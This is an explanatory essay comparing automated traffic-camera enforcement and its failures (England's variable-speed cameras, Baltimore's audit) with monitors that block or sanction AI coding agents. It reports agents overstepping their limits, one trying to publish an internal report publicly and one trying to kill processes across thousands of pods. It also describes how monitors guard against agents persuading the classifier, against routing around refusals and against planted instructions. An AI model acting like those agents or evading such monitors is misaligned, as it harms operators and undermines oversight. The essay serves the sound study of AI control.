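# What automated traffic enforcement teaches about machine-issued sanctions on AI agents

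## How traffic cameras and AI-agent monitors issue penalties

Automated traffic enforcement uses cameras and other sensors to detect driving offences and fine vehicle owners for them. In the United States it began in 1987, when Paradise Valley, Arizona, installed speed cameras, according to the Washington Traffic Safety Commission's *Automated Safety Enforcement, 2025 Annual Report 1* (2026). New York City has had red-light cameras since 1991 and speed cameras since 2014. Its speed cameras produced 5.7 million penalty notices in 2022, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Department of Transportation's Speed Camera Program* (2024).

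Software monitors now do a comparable job on AI agents. An AI agent is a model that pursues a task by taking actions itself, such as running code, sending messages or spending money. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and answers for it. A monitor checks the agent's actions against rules and can intervene. Until recently, coding agents mostly asked their users before doing anything risky. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic made a monitor the default for new sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code, on individual and team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). OpenAI offers a similar monitor for its coding agent, Codex.

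A sanction is a lasting loss or restriction imposed for a past act, such as a fine, a revoked permission or a suspended account. A halt stops an action or a whole run before it completes, whether or not a sanction follows. A traffic camera can only sanction, since the car has gone by the time anyone looks at the picture. An AI-agent monitor mostly halts, though repeated blocks can lead to an agent losing permission to act without asking first. Cities have already had to decide which sanctions on drivers a machine may issue alone and which need a person.

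### One speeding ticket

Suppose a car passes a Brooklyn school at 38 miles per hour where the limit is 25. The state legislature lets the city fine the owner of any vehicle going more than ten miles per hour over the limit in a school speed zone. When a radar unit measures a speed above that threshold, a camera records the vehicle and its number plate. No person is involved up to this point. Then, according to NYC DOT's *New York City Automated Speed Enforcement Program 2024 Report* (2024), a trained technician from the city's transportation department confirms the speed and throws out images spoiled by bad weather.

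Verra Mobility, the private contractor that maintains the cameras, screens events before the technician sees them. It discards events under criteria written by the city, which cover ambulances and fire engines, blocked or missing plates, and unclear pictures. The New York City Comptroller found that Verra rejected 36.6% of all events in 2022.

For New York residents, the city cannot send a notice unless the plate lookup matches the vehicle to a record at the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within 14 business days. The order of the stages varies from place to place. In Washington State, the lookup comes first, and the vendor's system drops events with no matching record before a city reviewer sees them.

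The notice goes to the registered owner because the camera does not photograph the driver. The fine is $50, regardless of the speed or how many earlier notices the owner has received. The owner can contest it before an administrative law judge online, by mail or in person. Washington gives owners more options. They can contest the ticket, in which case the city has the burden of proof, or accept it and ask for a smaller fine. They can also end the matter by signing a declaration that they were not driving.

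The last stage is an audit of the enforcement system as a whole. Verra checks the calibration of New York's cameras every year, and the Comptroller's auditors reviewed 195 of the events that the contractor had discarded. Washington law requires a city to audit its vendor's images every three years if the contract has no quality controls. It also forbids the city to pay the vendor a share of the fines.

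Reviewers in 29 Washington cities received 1,128,314 events in 2025, according to the Washington Traffic Safety Commission. Vehicle owners received 846,133 fines and 120,081 warnings, which leaves about 162,000 events (14%) that led to neither.

Red-light and bus-lane programmes also use cameras to detect violations and people to review them. In Washington, a camera detects a vehicle entering a junction on red, and a police officer or trained civilian approves or rejects the case. New York's regional transit authority, the MTA, uses cameras to catch drivers who obstruct bus lanes, and a city employee reviews each violation before the notice goes out. Phone and seatbelt cameras rely most on software, because radar cannot detect whether a driver has a phone in her lap. In Western Australia, according to the Road Safety Commission's *Safety cameras*, AI software examines every image and permanently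 deletes those with no suspected offence. At least two people then independently review each remaining image.

In all of these programmes, a person reviews the violations a machine flags before a penalty is issued. Dismissed cases get less attention. Nobody can check the images that Western Australia's software deletes, and the Comptroller objected that New York's transportation department could not see the events its contractor rejected, which the contractor purged after 45 days. Human review therefore protects innocent drivers but does little about offenders the machine fails to flag. That priority is sensible for a $50 fine, but less obviously so when an agent is about to delete a database.

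### One agent action

At Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but the monitor blocked the attempt. An action like that goes through most of the same stages as the car.

Anthropic's *Permission modes*, a page of the product's manual, lists what the monitor blocks by default: sending sensitive data outside, mass deletion in cloud storage, changes to live production systems, and several dozen more specific acts. Users can add rules, even with a passing remark such as "don't push," which applies for as long as it remains in the conversation.

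Nothing corresponds to the radar. The proposed command is itself the evidence, and it reaches the monitor before it runs.

Claude Code's auto mode first applies any allow, ask or deny rule the user has written. It then lets through read-only actions and edits inside the project folder, with a few exceptions. The remaining actions, mainly shell commands and network operations, go to the classifier, a second AI model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two passes: a quick yes-or-no filter that leans towards blocking, and a slower pass that reasons about whatever the filter flagged. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's own commentary because the agent could use it to persuade the classifier to allow an action. It also withholds the files and web pages the agent has read, because an attacker might have planted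 instructions in them.

The block itself is the penalty, and it takes effect without human review. The monitor doesn't need an equivalent of the plate lookup to find out whose agent it is, because it works within the user's own session. The agent receives a reason, usually the name of the rule, and the user receives a notification.

To appeal, the user opens a list of recently blocked actions and approves one, so that the agent may try again. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the manual page for the Codex monitor, describes a stricter process in which the approval covers one exact action and one retry, and the reviewer checks the retry and can refuse it again. Some refusals in Claude Code are close to final. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve certain actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside party, so a user who wants one done has to switch modes or run the command by hand.

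Audit is the least developed stage. Codex keeps transcripts of its reviews, which users can search before changing the policy. Anthropic had the safety company Apollo Research attack its classifier, which is closer to testing a traffic camera's radar than to reviewing past tickets.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative count from OpenAI's internal use. Of 10,000 agent actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, an area with restricted file and network access, and 720 needed permission to go beyond it. The Codex reviewer refused seven of those. The agent then continued by a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Unlike Washington's reviewers, who mostly confirm an accusation, the Codex reviewer mostly finds nothing wrong, because it checks every request to leave the sandbox and not only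 the suspicious ones.

### The ladder of responses

The mildest response is to block a single action and let the agent carry on, as Claude Code does. Codex also gives the agent reasons for the refusal and an instruction not to reach the same result by a workaround. The agent may continue only by a materially safer path, and otherwise must stop and ask.

Some monitors pause the agent for a person after repeated blocks. Claude Code goes back to asking its user for approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. Codex ends the agent's turn after three consecutive refusals, or ten within the last 50 reviews. These are still halts, but they begin to resemble sanctions because the agent's past acts count against it. The sanction is mild in Claude Code, where the agent resumes working without approvals as soon as the user approves the next action.

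The heavier responses restrict what the agent can do afterward. A provider can limit the rate of its actions or switch it to a weaker model, which keeps the task going with less capacity for harm. Whoever controls a credential, the key or token that gives the agent access to a system, can revoke it. The provider can also suspend the whole account.

In Claude Code, an agent can lose a permission, but a person makes that decision. The first time an agent in auto mode tries to read files outside its project folder, the software prompts the user, who can refuse the read and bar all such reads in later sessions too. The most complete scheme for rate limits and suspensions is a proposal in Johnson's *Deliberative Curation* (2026), for agents that jointly maintain a body of knowledge. Offenders move from warnings through rate limits and suspended privileges to bans, and at the higher levels the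 operator receives a notice. An agent whose errors look random goes into a time-limited quarantine instead, on the assumption that it is broken rather than hostile. Johnson's simulation of 100 agents never triggered the sanctions, so their effect remains untested.

### Error terms

If a camera flags an ambulance for driving through a red light with its lights flashing, that is a false positive. The false positive rate is the share of innocent acts that the machine flags as violations. The Comptroller's auditors found a false negative, a speeding postal vehicle that the contractor had excused as an emergency vehicle. The false negative rate is the share of real violations that the machine misses.

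Precision is the share of flagged acts that are real violations, and it is easy to confuse with the false positive rate. Suppose 10,000 cars pass a camera and 1,000 of them are speeding. The camera flags 900 of the speeders and 90 of the 9,000 law-abiding cars. Its false positive rate is 90/9,000, or 1%, and its false negative rate is 100/1,000, or 10%. Its precision is 900/990, or about 91%.

If a monitor with the same two error rates checks 10,000 agent actions, ten of them dangerous, it catches nine of the ten and blocks about 100 harmless actions. Its precision is therefore 9/109, or roughly 8%. Precision is lower than before because violations are rarer, even though the error rates are the same. A monitor with a very low false positive rate may still be wrong most of the times it intervenes. How much that matters depends on the consequences of the intervention: a blocked command means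 the agent has to retry, while a suspended account could do the operator much more harm.

In human review, a person checks the machine's finding before the penalty takes effect, as when a technician notices the ambulance and drops the case. An appeal is a way to challenge the penalty after it has gone out, either through the issuing agency or at a tribunal. For example, the owner might tell a court that someone else was driving.

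### Three degrees of automation

In the least automated arrangement, nothing happens until a person approves it. New York's technicians work this way, as does Claude Code's manual mode, in which the agent asks before most edits and commands.

In the middle arrangement, the machine's decision takes effect unless a person overturns it. Blocks in Claude Code and Codex work this way while the user is at the keyboard. A traffic equivalent would be a ticket that a computer sends overnight unless an officer cancels it.

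In the most automated cases, no person is involved. An unattended Claude Code run may have nobody to ask, in which case a blocked action does not run and the agent continues with its task, no matter how many blocks accumulate.

One programme can mix these degrees. Western Australia's cameras acquit with no person involved and accuse only with two.

The choice between automatic penalties and human review depends partly on how reliable the machine's findings are. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) replayed recorded runs of a coding agent through a monitor that looks for repetitive loops, a sign that the run will fail. At a strict threshold, every alarm was correct, but the monitor caught only 11.3% of failures. At a looser threshold, it caught 85.2% of failures with 86.4% precision. The paper describes the strict setting as suitable for resetting agents automatically and the looser one as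 good enough for alerting a person. A designer of sanctions faces the same tradeoff between catching more violations and avoiding false alarms, although a failed run is not itself a violation.

Putting a person in the process does not guarantee correct decisions either. Anthropic defended its change of default with an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each encountered one dangerous command during a coding session. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while the monitor stopped 89%. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users.

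### Where the comparison may fail

Fines deter violations by making people expect a penalty, but each fine arrives after the violation, when the driver may already have hit somebody. A block, such as a speed limiter in a car, prevents the violation by making it impossible.

Traffic cameras and AI-agent monitors differ in what happens when a review is missing. In June and July 2025, San Francisco sent fewer speed-camera warnings than there were speeding events, partly because it lacked staff for the manual review that the programme requires, according to *Our Speed Cameras are Working*, from the city's transport agency, SFMTA. The shortage spared some drivers a warning. When Claude Code's monitor returns no verdict, the software refuses the action and the user's work stops.

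A driver dislikes losing $50 and remembers it. Many AI agents keep no memory between interactions, as Johnson points out, so an agent sanctioned in one interaction may have no record of it in the next. The sanction then has to either restrict the agent's access through the surrounding software or reach the operator, as a camera fine reaches the car's owner.

Agents also work faster than people. Johnson writes that in shared knowledge bases, they can contribute and review material orders of magnitude faster. In another incident at Anthropic, an agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its software, and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Washington allows 14 days to mail a notice to a driver, during which an agent that acts once every five seconds would take about 240,000 actions.

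## Turning a rule into code, and what happens when the code is wrong

A speed limit seems like one of the easiest laws for a machine to enforce, because the limit is a number and a sensor can measure whether a car exceeds it. Shay, Hartzog, Nelson and Conti tested that impression in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013). Two of them presented the paper at a Stanford conference on robotics and law, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013).

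### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

The researchers fitted a car with a sensor that logged its speed over an hour-long commute, and asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of the speed limits along the way. According to the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, each programmer worked alone and wrote a program that counted violations and issued mock tickets. The researchers told one group to apply the letter of the law and another to apply its intent. They gave a third group a software specification that had gone through legal review.

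The programmers all worked from the same speeds and limits, yet their programs issued anything from no tickets to one ticket for every sensor reading above the limit. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015), a later article by the same four researchers, reports that the strictest interpretation gave a typical driver more than 500 tickets for the hour. The same route never had more than two police cars on a given day, and often had none. The legally reviewed specification narrowed the differences between programs but did not remove them.

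Much of the spread came from how programmers counted offences, which speed-limit laws had never needed to specify. A police officer with a speed gun gets one reading per car, but a sensor inside the car produces a continuous stream, so the programmer has to decide whether each reading above the limit is a separate offence or a run of them counts as one. *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) quotes the researchers' point that the programmer must also decide whether a longer offence is worse.

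The rule "do not exceed 30" can be translated into code in several defensible ways that produce different numbers of tickets. Suppose the sensor takes a reading every second, and a car exceeds the limit for two minutes, drops below it for three seconds behind a lorry, and then exceeds it for another two minutes. A program that issues a ticket for each reading over the limit issues 240. One that merges consecutive readings over the limit issues two, and one that also ignores short dips below the limit issues one.

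The programmers had no legal training, the tickets were mock, and the data came from only one drive. A real transport department would notice a driver with 500 tickets before it sent them out. So the experiment is poor evidence of how often real programmes go wrong, but better evidence of how many decisions are left to the programmer even when the rule is a single number.

Agent monitors have the same counting problem. If an agent in Claude Code tries one forbidden command three times with slightly different wording, it reaches the three blocks in a row that trigger a pause, although a person might count one violation and two retries. The difference matters little when the consequence is a pause. If the same counter suspended the operator's account, who lost access would depend on the definition of "one violation", which a programmer might have chosen without much thought.

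### Tolerance margins and deliberate slack

A tolerance margin is the gap between the legal limit and the point at which the machine records a violation. In New York it is ten miles per hour. Red-light cameras often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds after the light changes, as Hartzog and colleagues note. British police guidance allows more case-by-case judgment. A Home Office minister told Parliament in December 2025 that the guidance advocates proportionality and discretion, according to Beyond the Vote's *Written question · 17 December 2025 · to the Home Office* (2025).

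One reason for a margin is measurement error. Suppose a sensor's readings scatter around the true speed in a bell curve with a standard deviation of one mile per hour, and a driver travels at exactly 30 in a 30 zone. With no margin, half of the readings would wrongly count as violations. A margin of two miles per hour reduces that share to about 2.3%, and a margin of three reduces it to about 0.13%.

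A 0.13% chance of wrongly showing a driver speeding may be acceptable for a roadside camera that takes one reading. But a sensor that checks the same driver every second for an hour takes 3,600 readings, and if the errors are independent, about five will be wrong. A margin wide enough for occasional checks can therefore be too narrow for continuous ones. Agent monitors are closer to the continuous case because they check a long series of actions within a single run.

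Margins also let drivers avoid fines for small violations that the sensor has measured correctly. A driver who passes a New York school at 34 miles per hour is breaking the 25 limit but won't get a camera fine. Hartzog and colleagues defend this kind of leniency in general, arguing that legislators wrote most laws expecting enforcement to be expensive and patchy. A penalty that seems reasonable when the police catch one speeding driver in a thousand may be absurd when a machine catches every one.

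They divide law enforcement into surveillance (detecting a possible offence), analysis (deciding guilt) and action (carrying out the penalty). Under their proposed conservation principle, a government that automates one of these stages should deliberately keep or add inefficiency and human judgement in the others. If cameras detect possible offences, people should review them. If software also decides guilt, a person should review its decisions, and if penalties go out automatically, people should hear the appeals.

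They list human involvement as one source of useful friction. Another is what they call governors, legal or technical limits on how far a system may go, such as the authorisation police need before a wiretap. They also include countermeasures by the public, such as masks that defeat face recognition, and suggest that lawmakers should sometimes leave these legal.

One argument for slack in enforcement is that a program can only allow for situations its designers thought of. A driver may speed to get someone to hospital, or swerve across a line to avoid a fallen tree. The article also cites Thoreau, Gandhi and Martin Luther King to argue that a society in which nobody can break a law loses a means of changing bad ones.

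The paper concedes that automation is more consistent and can reduce the bias that comes with an officer's discretion. This weakens its argument more than it acknowledges, because slack that depends on whether an officer is present or feels lenient spares some drivers and not others for no good reason. A better rule could prevent the 500 tickets, for example by treating a continuous stretch of speeding as one offence, and a published margin would give every driver the same leniency. But neither remedy helps the driver on her way to hospital, so the argument for keeping a person somewhere in the process still holds in her case.

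The political argument applies little to agents, because operators do not deploy them to protest against company policy, but the argument about how people write rules applies well. A company may tell its staff not to share internal documents with outsiders, and everyone understands that the press office will still send out press releases it drafted internally. An agent monitor that applies the rule literally will block the press release. Most workplace rules rely on readers to fill in such exceptions, so an operator who turns them into code has to write the exceptions down or give the monitor some discretion.

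Hartzog and colleagues also repeat an example from their earlier research, in which a repair crew forgets to take down an electronic construction-zone sign and a robotic car crawls along a freeway at 15 miles per hour. The car is following a rule that should no longer apply. Something very similar soon happened on English motorways and led to fines.

### England's variable-speed cameras

On some English motorways and A-roads, electronic signs change the speed limit according to conditions, and the speed cameras have to use the limit displayed at the time. National Highways, the government-owned company that runs the roads, began upgrading the cameras in 2019. After the upgrade, the limit a camera used could differ from the one on the sign.

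*Major speed camera error could lead to £2,500 payouts* (Visavadia, 2025) reports that the cameras kept enforcing the old speed limit for about ten seconds after a new one appeared. If the signs raised the limit from 50 to 70 and a driver accelerated to 65 within those ten seconds, the camera would record a violation even though she was obeying the sign.

A lag of that kind cannot explain every case. If the limit fell from 70 to 50, a camera still on the old limit would miss speeding drivers, not accuse innocent ones. Yet the roads minister, Lightwood, told Parliament in December 2025 that some drivers had not had enough time to respond to a change (*Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network*). *Camera Says Yes, Computer Says No!*, a comment by the law firm Irwin Mitchell, suggests how both errors could arise. It connects the fault with a ten-second grace period that should stop the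 cameras from activating just after the limit changes in either direction. If a camera starts counting before the driver can see the new limit, the grace period ends too early and the camera flags her while she is still slowing down.

National Highways first learned of a problem in January 2025, according to an official review by Tracey Westall. Ames (2026), a transport blogger and harsh critic of the company, quotes the review at length in *Cover-up, spin and defensiveness do not breed confidence*. The quoted passages are themselves severe. They list "incorrect assumptions about the cause and scale," limited use of data, "voices not heard," and a failure to follow the company's own crisis procedures. Press coverage of the review cited ten missed opportunities to bring the problem under control.

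National Highways told the Department for Transport about the problem eight months later, on 10 September 2025, after a driver on the M5 motorway had challenged a speeding offence. The company was still extending its analysis to other sites at that point. On 13 October it told ministers that the problem was national, and four days later it instructed its camera supplier to stop sending variable-speed data to the police.

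By then the cameras had produced about 2,650 wrong activations since 2021. Not every activation leads to a penalty, so the police wrongly penalised fewer drivers than that. The cameras averaged about 1.5 wrong activations a day. At that rate, they would have wrongly flagged roughly 400 drivers between the first warning in January and the pause in October.

The National Police Chiefs' Council told all affected forces to drop prosecutions in progress, including those that did not result from the fault. As a result, police cancelled tens of thousands of places on speed awareness courses, which drivers can take instead of a penalty, and discontinued thousands of older fines and prosecutions. Most of the drivers who benefited must have been speeding, because there were far more cancellations than wrong activations.

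The public heard nothing until December. Lightwood said ministers had not wanted to undermine confidence in enforcement, or change how people drove, before they had an approved solution. National Highways' *Fix being rolled out after variable speed camera anomaly* (2025) announced one on 15 December, describing it as a data check that would ensure nobody faced a wrongful prosecution. Lightwood promised refunds and the removal of penalty points, and ordered a search of the records back to 2019.

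Some losses are harder to reverse than a fine. In January 2026 the transport minister Lord Hendy told the House of Lords that drivers could contact National Highways with evidence of other costs, such as those of losing a licence (Parallel Parliament, *Wednesday 21st January 2026*, 2026).

The government commissioned Westall's review the same month. She was a non-executive director of the transport department, so the review was independent of National Highways but less clearly independent of the ministers who oversee it. The Department for Transport's *Independent review on the National Highways (NH) speeding enforcement issue* (2026) sets out her remit, which covered the cause of the fault, the missed chances to find it, and the company's supervision of its suppliers, but not blame or legal liability.

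The fix took far longer than the December announcement implied. *Speed camera go-slow continues* (Ames, 2026) reports that it was still not in place in October 2026. On 17 November the government published the review and announced that further testing had uncovered a possible second fault, which came from the same 2019 upgrade. The Home Office then revoked the camera's type approval, the official certification that a camera model is fit for enforcement. As a result, none of the 154 cameras could be used to catch speeding drivers, according to *154 speed cameras deactivated after drivers are wrongly fined* (Jervis, 2026). National Highways ended its arrangement with the cameras' supplier, Verra Mobility, which also maintains New York City's speed cameras.

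The cameras kept their type approval throughout the years they were flagging innocent drivers. The known fault was in how the cameras and signs worked together, so certifying the camera model offered little protection against it. The Home Office was already reviewing its approval standard in November 2025, before the fault became public, according to Parallel Parliament's *Roads* (2025).

### Why a low average hid the fault

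Ministers repeatedly described the fault as small. The affected cameras activated about 6 million times over the period, and 2,650 of those activations, or 0.044%, were wrong. In the terms used for monitors, the cameras had a precision of at least 99.9% when counting only this fault, which few enforcement systems of any kind could match.

However, the errors occurred in the seconds around a change of limit. Neither Lightwood's statement nor National Highways' announcement gives the number of activations in those seconds, which is needed to judge the risk to a driver. For a rough estimate, suppose each sign changed 20 times a day and the camera might be wrong for ten seconds around each change. Those periods would add up to 200 seconds, or 0.23% of the day. If activations were equally likely at any time, about 14,000 of the 6 million would fall within those periods, and 2,650 of them would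 be wrong. The error rate would be 19% in those periods, compared with 0.044% overall.

The number of changes per day is an assumption, so the true rate inside the window could be higher or lower. Even so, a driver who passed inside that window faced a very different rate from the average.

Random checks would probably have missed the fault too. If English auditors had drawn 195 activations at random, the number of events the New York City Comptroller's auditors reviewed, they would have had about an 8% chance of picking even one of the wrong ones. For a 95% chance, they would have needed roughly 6,800. They would also have had to compare the time of each activation with when the sign changed, because the measured speeds were correct. A much smaller sample would have been enough if they had drawn it only from activations in the seconds after a sign change.

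The choice of denominator also affects how large the error seems. The government said the error affected cameras on 0.2% of England's roads. The same cameras covered 440 miles, or 10% of the national network of motorways and major A-roads. Ames suspects that the fault affected every camera of that model, in which case the figure would be 100% of the equipment. This last figure is the most useful for finding a shared fault, because it directs attention to what the affected cameras have in common.

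### Shared faults with other causes

In September 2026 Ireland's state auditor reported on faults in two fixed speed cameras. According to *C&AG* (Cunningham, 2026), the authorities had to invalidate more than 2,700 offences, and the wrong fines came to hundreds of thousands of euro. Those two cameras did about as much damage as 154 badly synchronised ones in England. A fault in a single sensor is usually easier to find than the English fault, because a second device at the same spot should give a different reading, whereas in England a second camera of the same model would have repeated the mistake.

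Other failures occur after the camera records a violation. In Colorado Springs in 2026, a charging error made some drivers pay twice for one violation, though the evidence against them may still have been sound. An agency can catch this kind of software fault by comparing the number of violations with the number of charges, without reviewing any photographs.

Legal faults are harder for engineers to detect because every part of the machine can be working correctly. Canberra issued seatbelt fines in 2026 without proper legal authority. In London, a court found the 40-mile-per-hour limit on a stretch of the A20 invalid, which put 66,000 fines in doubt, according to BriefTea's *Court finds A20 40mph limit was invalid, putting 66,000 fines in doubt*, a short digest of a GB News report. A calibration test would not have prevented the A20 fines, which, if that number is right, outnumber the wrong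 activations from the English camera fault by about 25 to 1.

Sorting these failures by cause suggests where to look for similar ones in agent monitors:

| Cause | Traffic case | Possible counterpart for an agent | Check that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Two defective cameras in Ireland | A log that records the wrong command or the wrong agent | Compare with a second, independent log |
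| Clock or signage | English cameras out of step with the signs | A monitor that applies an old list of permissions | Compare each decision with the rule in force at that moment |
| Software after detection | Double charging in Colorado Springs | One violation that the system counts twice towards a suspension | Compare the number of violations with the number of sanctions |
| Law | Canberra's seatbelt fines and the A20 limit | A rule that nobody with authority over the agent has adopted | Have a person confirm who made the rule and whether they could |

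The legal row can apply to software too, because agent rules can have informal origins. In Claude Code, a user can create one just by saying "don't push" in passing. That is convenient when the consequence is a blocked command. But it would be a weak basis for suspending anyone's account, because the user may not have meant to make a rule and may have no authority to punish anyone for breaking it.

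### Which rules a monitor can enforce exactly

A speed limit is easy to enforce because one reading above the limit establishes a violation, and nothing the driver does later can undo it. The computer scientist Fred Schneider generalised this idea in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), a paper about monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it just before it breaks a rule.

We can treat an agent's run as a sequence of actions, and a rule as the set of runs it permits. The monitor sees only the actions so far. It can enforce a rule exactly if two conditions hold. Every forbidden run must contain an action after which no continuation could make the run permitted, and the monitor must be able to recognise that action from its record and stop it. Computer scientists call rules that meet the first condition safety properties. Schneider showed that a monitor that can only stop runs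 cannot exactly enforce any other kind of rule.

Some safety properties require the monitor to keep track of earlier actions. One example is the rule "send no messages outside the company after opening the payroll file." The monitor starts in a state that allows sending. When the agent opens the file, the monitor moves to a second state that blocks messages outside the company. Neither action is a violation by itself, but the monitor can detect a violation from their order in the record, without inferring what the agent intended.

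A monitor can never detect a violation of the rule "remove your temporary access when you have finished" during an unfinished run, because the agent might still comply. An operator can solve this by adding a deadline. "Remove your temporary access within an hour" is a safety property, because if the agent still has access after an hour, no later action can repair the breach.

Other rules depend on a comparison between runs. Suppose an agent serves many customers, and its answer to one must not be influenced by another's private data. An operator cannot tell from the record of a single run whether the agent complied, because that depends on whether it would have answered differently if the private data had been different. Clarkson and Schneider named such rules hyperproperties in a 2010 paper. An operator can replace one with a stricter rule that a monitor can enforce, for instance that an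 agent which has opened one customer's file may not write to any other customer. That prevents the leak but also blocks many harmless messages, so even a monitor that enforces the new rule exactly does not do quite what the operator wanted.

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) showed that a monitor can enforce a wider class of rules if it can suppress an action or insert one of its own, rather than only stop the run. For example, a monitor could hold back a purchase until the agent has recorded a matching approval, and then release both together. The coding monitors in Claude Code and Codex have a simple version of this power, since they usually refuse a single action and let the agent continue.

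Many of the most important rules fail because the record doesn't contain the facts that decide the case. Anthropic's list of blocked acts includes sending sensitive data outside. A monitor can detect a file going to an external address, but whether the data is sensitive depends on its meaning, and whether the recipient is entitled to it may depend on a contract the monitor can't access. Even a simple command may not show what it will do. If an agent runs an existing script called "cleanup," the command includes the script's name but not the files it will delete.

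| Rule for an agent | What would settle a violation | Exact enforcement by a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Never call the delete function on the live database | One logged call | Yes |
| Send nothing outside after opening the payroll file | The order of two logged actions | Yes, if the monitor remembers the first |
| Remove temporary access when finished | Nothing, while the run continues | Only with a deadline |
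| Do not let one customer's data influence another's answer | A comparison between runs | No, except through a stricter rule |
| Do not send sensitive data outside | The meaning of the data and the recipient's rights | No, it needs judgement |

Claude Code's auto mode is divided in the same way. It applies the user's written rules by matching commands to patterns, while its classifier makes judgements and can be wrong in the way a person can. The error rate of those judgements measures individual errors, which behave differently from shared faults.

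An exact rule avoids disputes about what it means, but the monitor may still not have the current rule. The English cameras enforced variable speed limits, which are as exact as a rule can be, and comparing one number with another required no judgement. The comparison was correct, but the limit was out of date or applied too soon. This is a reason for caution about letting machines sanction agents on their own wherever a rule is exact.

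### Outdated permissions and shared monitors

Suppose a company lets its purchasing agent spend up to $500 on a single order. At 2:00 the finance department raises the limit to $2,000. The agent receives the change immediately, but the monitor works from its own copy of the permission list, which it refreshes every ten minutes. At 2:03 the agent places a $900 order, and the monitor blocks it and records a violation. Like the English driver who accelerated under a sign showing 70, the agent was cited for breaking a limit that had already been raised.

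If finance lowers the limit from $2,000 to $500, the same delay has the opposite effect, and the monitor approves a $900 order that it should refuse. An outdated list produces false positives after a rule becomes looser and false negatives after it becomes stricter. The operator will probably hear about the false positives first, because somebody's order has failed. The improper purchases may go unnoticed until the accounts arrive.

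Security engineers have long known a related problem, in which a program checks a permission and then acts on it after the permission has changed. They usually fix it by making the check and the act a single step. A monitor can come close to this if, at the moment of the action, it gets the current rule from the system that issues permissions. That slows every action and makes the monitor depend on another system, which is presumably why a designer would keep a local copy. A reasonable compromise would be to use the local copy for halts, where a mistake only means a retry, and to check the original before imposing anything that lasts.

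The grace period on English roads, which gives drivers time to slow down after the limit drops, would also be useful for agents. An agent may be halfway through moving a database when a new rule forbids the next step, and stopping at once could leave the data in two incomplete pieces. If the step is dangerous, the monitor should still block it. But an agent that acted before the new rule reached it doesn't deserve a sanction, so the monitor should count violations only after confirming that the rule was delivered.

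Sharing one monitor among many agents increases the damage that an outdated or faulty rule can do. Suppose 10,000 agents each face one decision a day, and the monitor is wrong 0.04% of the time. If the errors are independent, it averages four mistakes a day, with a standard deviation of two, and the operators can deal with them one by one. Now suppose all the errors come from a shared fault that affects every agent on the same day, once in 2,500 days. The monitor then makes 10,000 mistakes on that day and none on the others. The average is still four a day, but the standard deviation is about 200.

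Nobody could tell these two monitors apart by their error rates until the bad day arrived. In a test of a few weeks, the second would probably look perfect. Real systems will fall somewhere between the two extremes, as the English cameras did. Their fault appeared only around changes of speed limit and never affected all drivers at once. A provider that runs one classifier for all its customers is closer to the extreme where errors are shared. If an update makes the classifier misread a common command, every agent that uses the command will get the same refusal on the same morning.

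A shared monitor does at least let the provider fix a known fault everywhere with one correction. How quickly the provider finds the fault depends on its records. If it records which versions of the rule and the classifier produced each decision, it can compare errors before and after every update, and look separately at the minutes after a change in permissions. In England, that last check would have shown a cluster of activations just after the signs changed.

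The provider also needs these records to reliably undo wrongful sanctions, because a monitor that sanctions agents on its own could make thousands of mistakes in an hour. The English police dropped cases whether or not the fault had affected them, and so let off many drivers who had been speeding. A provider that cannot tell which suspensions came from a faulty rule would face a similar choice between restoring dangerous agents and keeping innocent operators locked out. If it can trace each suspension to a version of the rule, it can lift the wrong ones and leave the others in place.

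## How often the machine accuses the innocent

The 0.044% figure for England's variable-speed cameras is a share of activations, many of which never lead to a penalty. An agency can instead count wrong tickets as a share of the tickets it sends, or count only the tickets it withdraws. People call all three measures an "error rate", though they can differ widely for the same camera.

Suppose a camera activates 1,000 times and 100 of those activations are wrong. Reviewers discard 200 activations, including 60 of the wrong ones, so the agency sends 800 tickets, of which 40 are wrong. Ten of the 40 owners who received wrong tickets complain, and the agency withdraws their tickets. In this example, 10% of activations are wrong, 5% of tickets are wrong, and 1.25% of tickets are withdrawn. An owner who has just received a ticket needs the 5% figure. The agency is most likely to have the 1.25% figure,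 because it can calculate that without looking for errors nobody reported.

Withdrawals can also overstate the errors, as in England, where police dropped many sound cases along with the bad ones. The false positive rate is the share of innocent acts that the machine wrongly flags, and none of these figures measures it. To calculate it, an agency would have to count the law-abiding cars that drove past, which a database of tickets doesn't include.

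### Baltimore's secret audit

In 2012 the Baltimore Sun revealed that at least seven of the city's 83 speed cameras were prone to fining drivers who were not speeding, according to CityLab's *A Plan to Fix Baltimore's Speed Cameras By Reversing the Incentives* (2014). Xerox State and Local Solutions, the contractor that ran the cameras, acknowledged problems with five. City officials put the error rate at "one-quarter of one percent."

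The city then hired a consultant, URS Corp., to check the cameras' accuracy during 2012. URS found an error rate of more than 10%, about 40 times the official figure. The city received the findings in April 2013 and refused council members' requests to release them. They became public the following January, when Broadwater and Calvert (2014) reported data from the audit in *Secret audit found city speed cameras had high error rates*.

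Baltimore issued roughly 700,000 speed-camera tickets at $40 each in fiscal year 2012, according to Techdirt's *Secret Audit Of Baltimore's Speed Cams*. At the city's error rate of 0.25%, 1,750 of them would have been wrong. At a 10% error rate, 70,000 would have been wrong, and drivers would have owed $2.8 million for offences they did not commit. Error rates also varied widely by camera. WORLD's *Speed trap flap snares Baltimore officials* reports that one camera was wrong 45% of the time and another 58%, so a driver ticketed by the second was more likely innocent than guilty.

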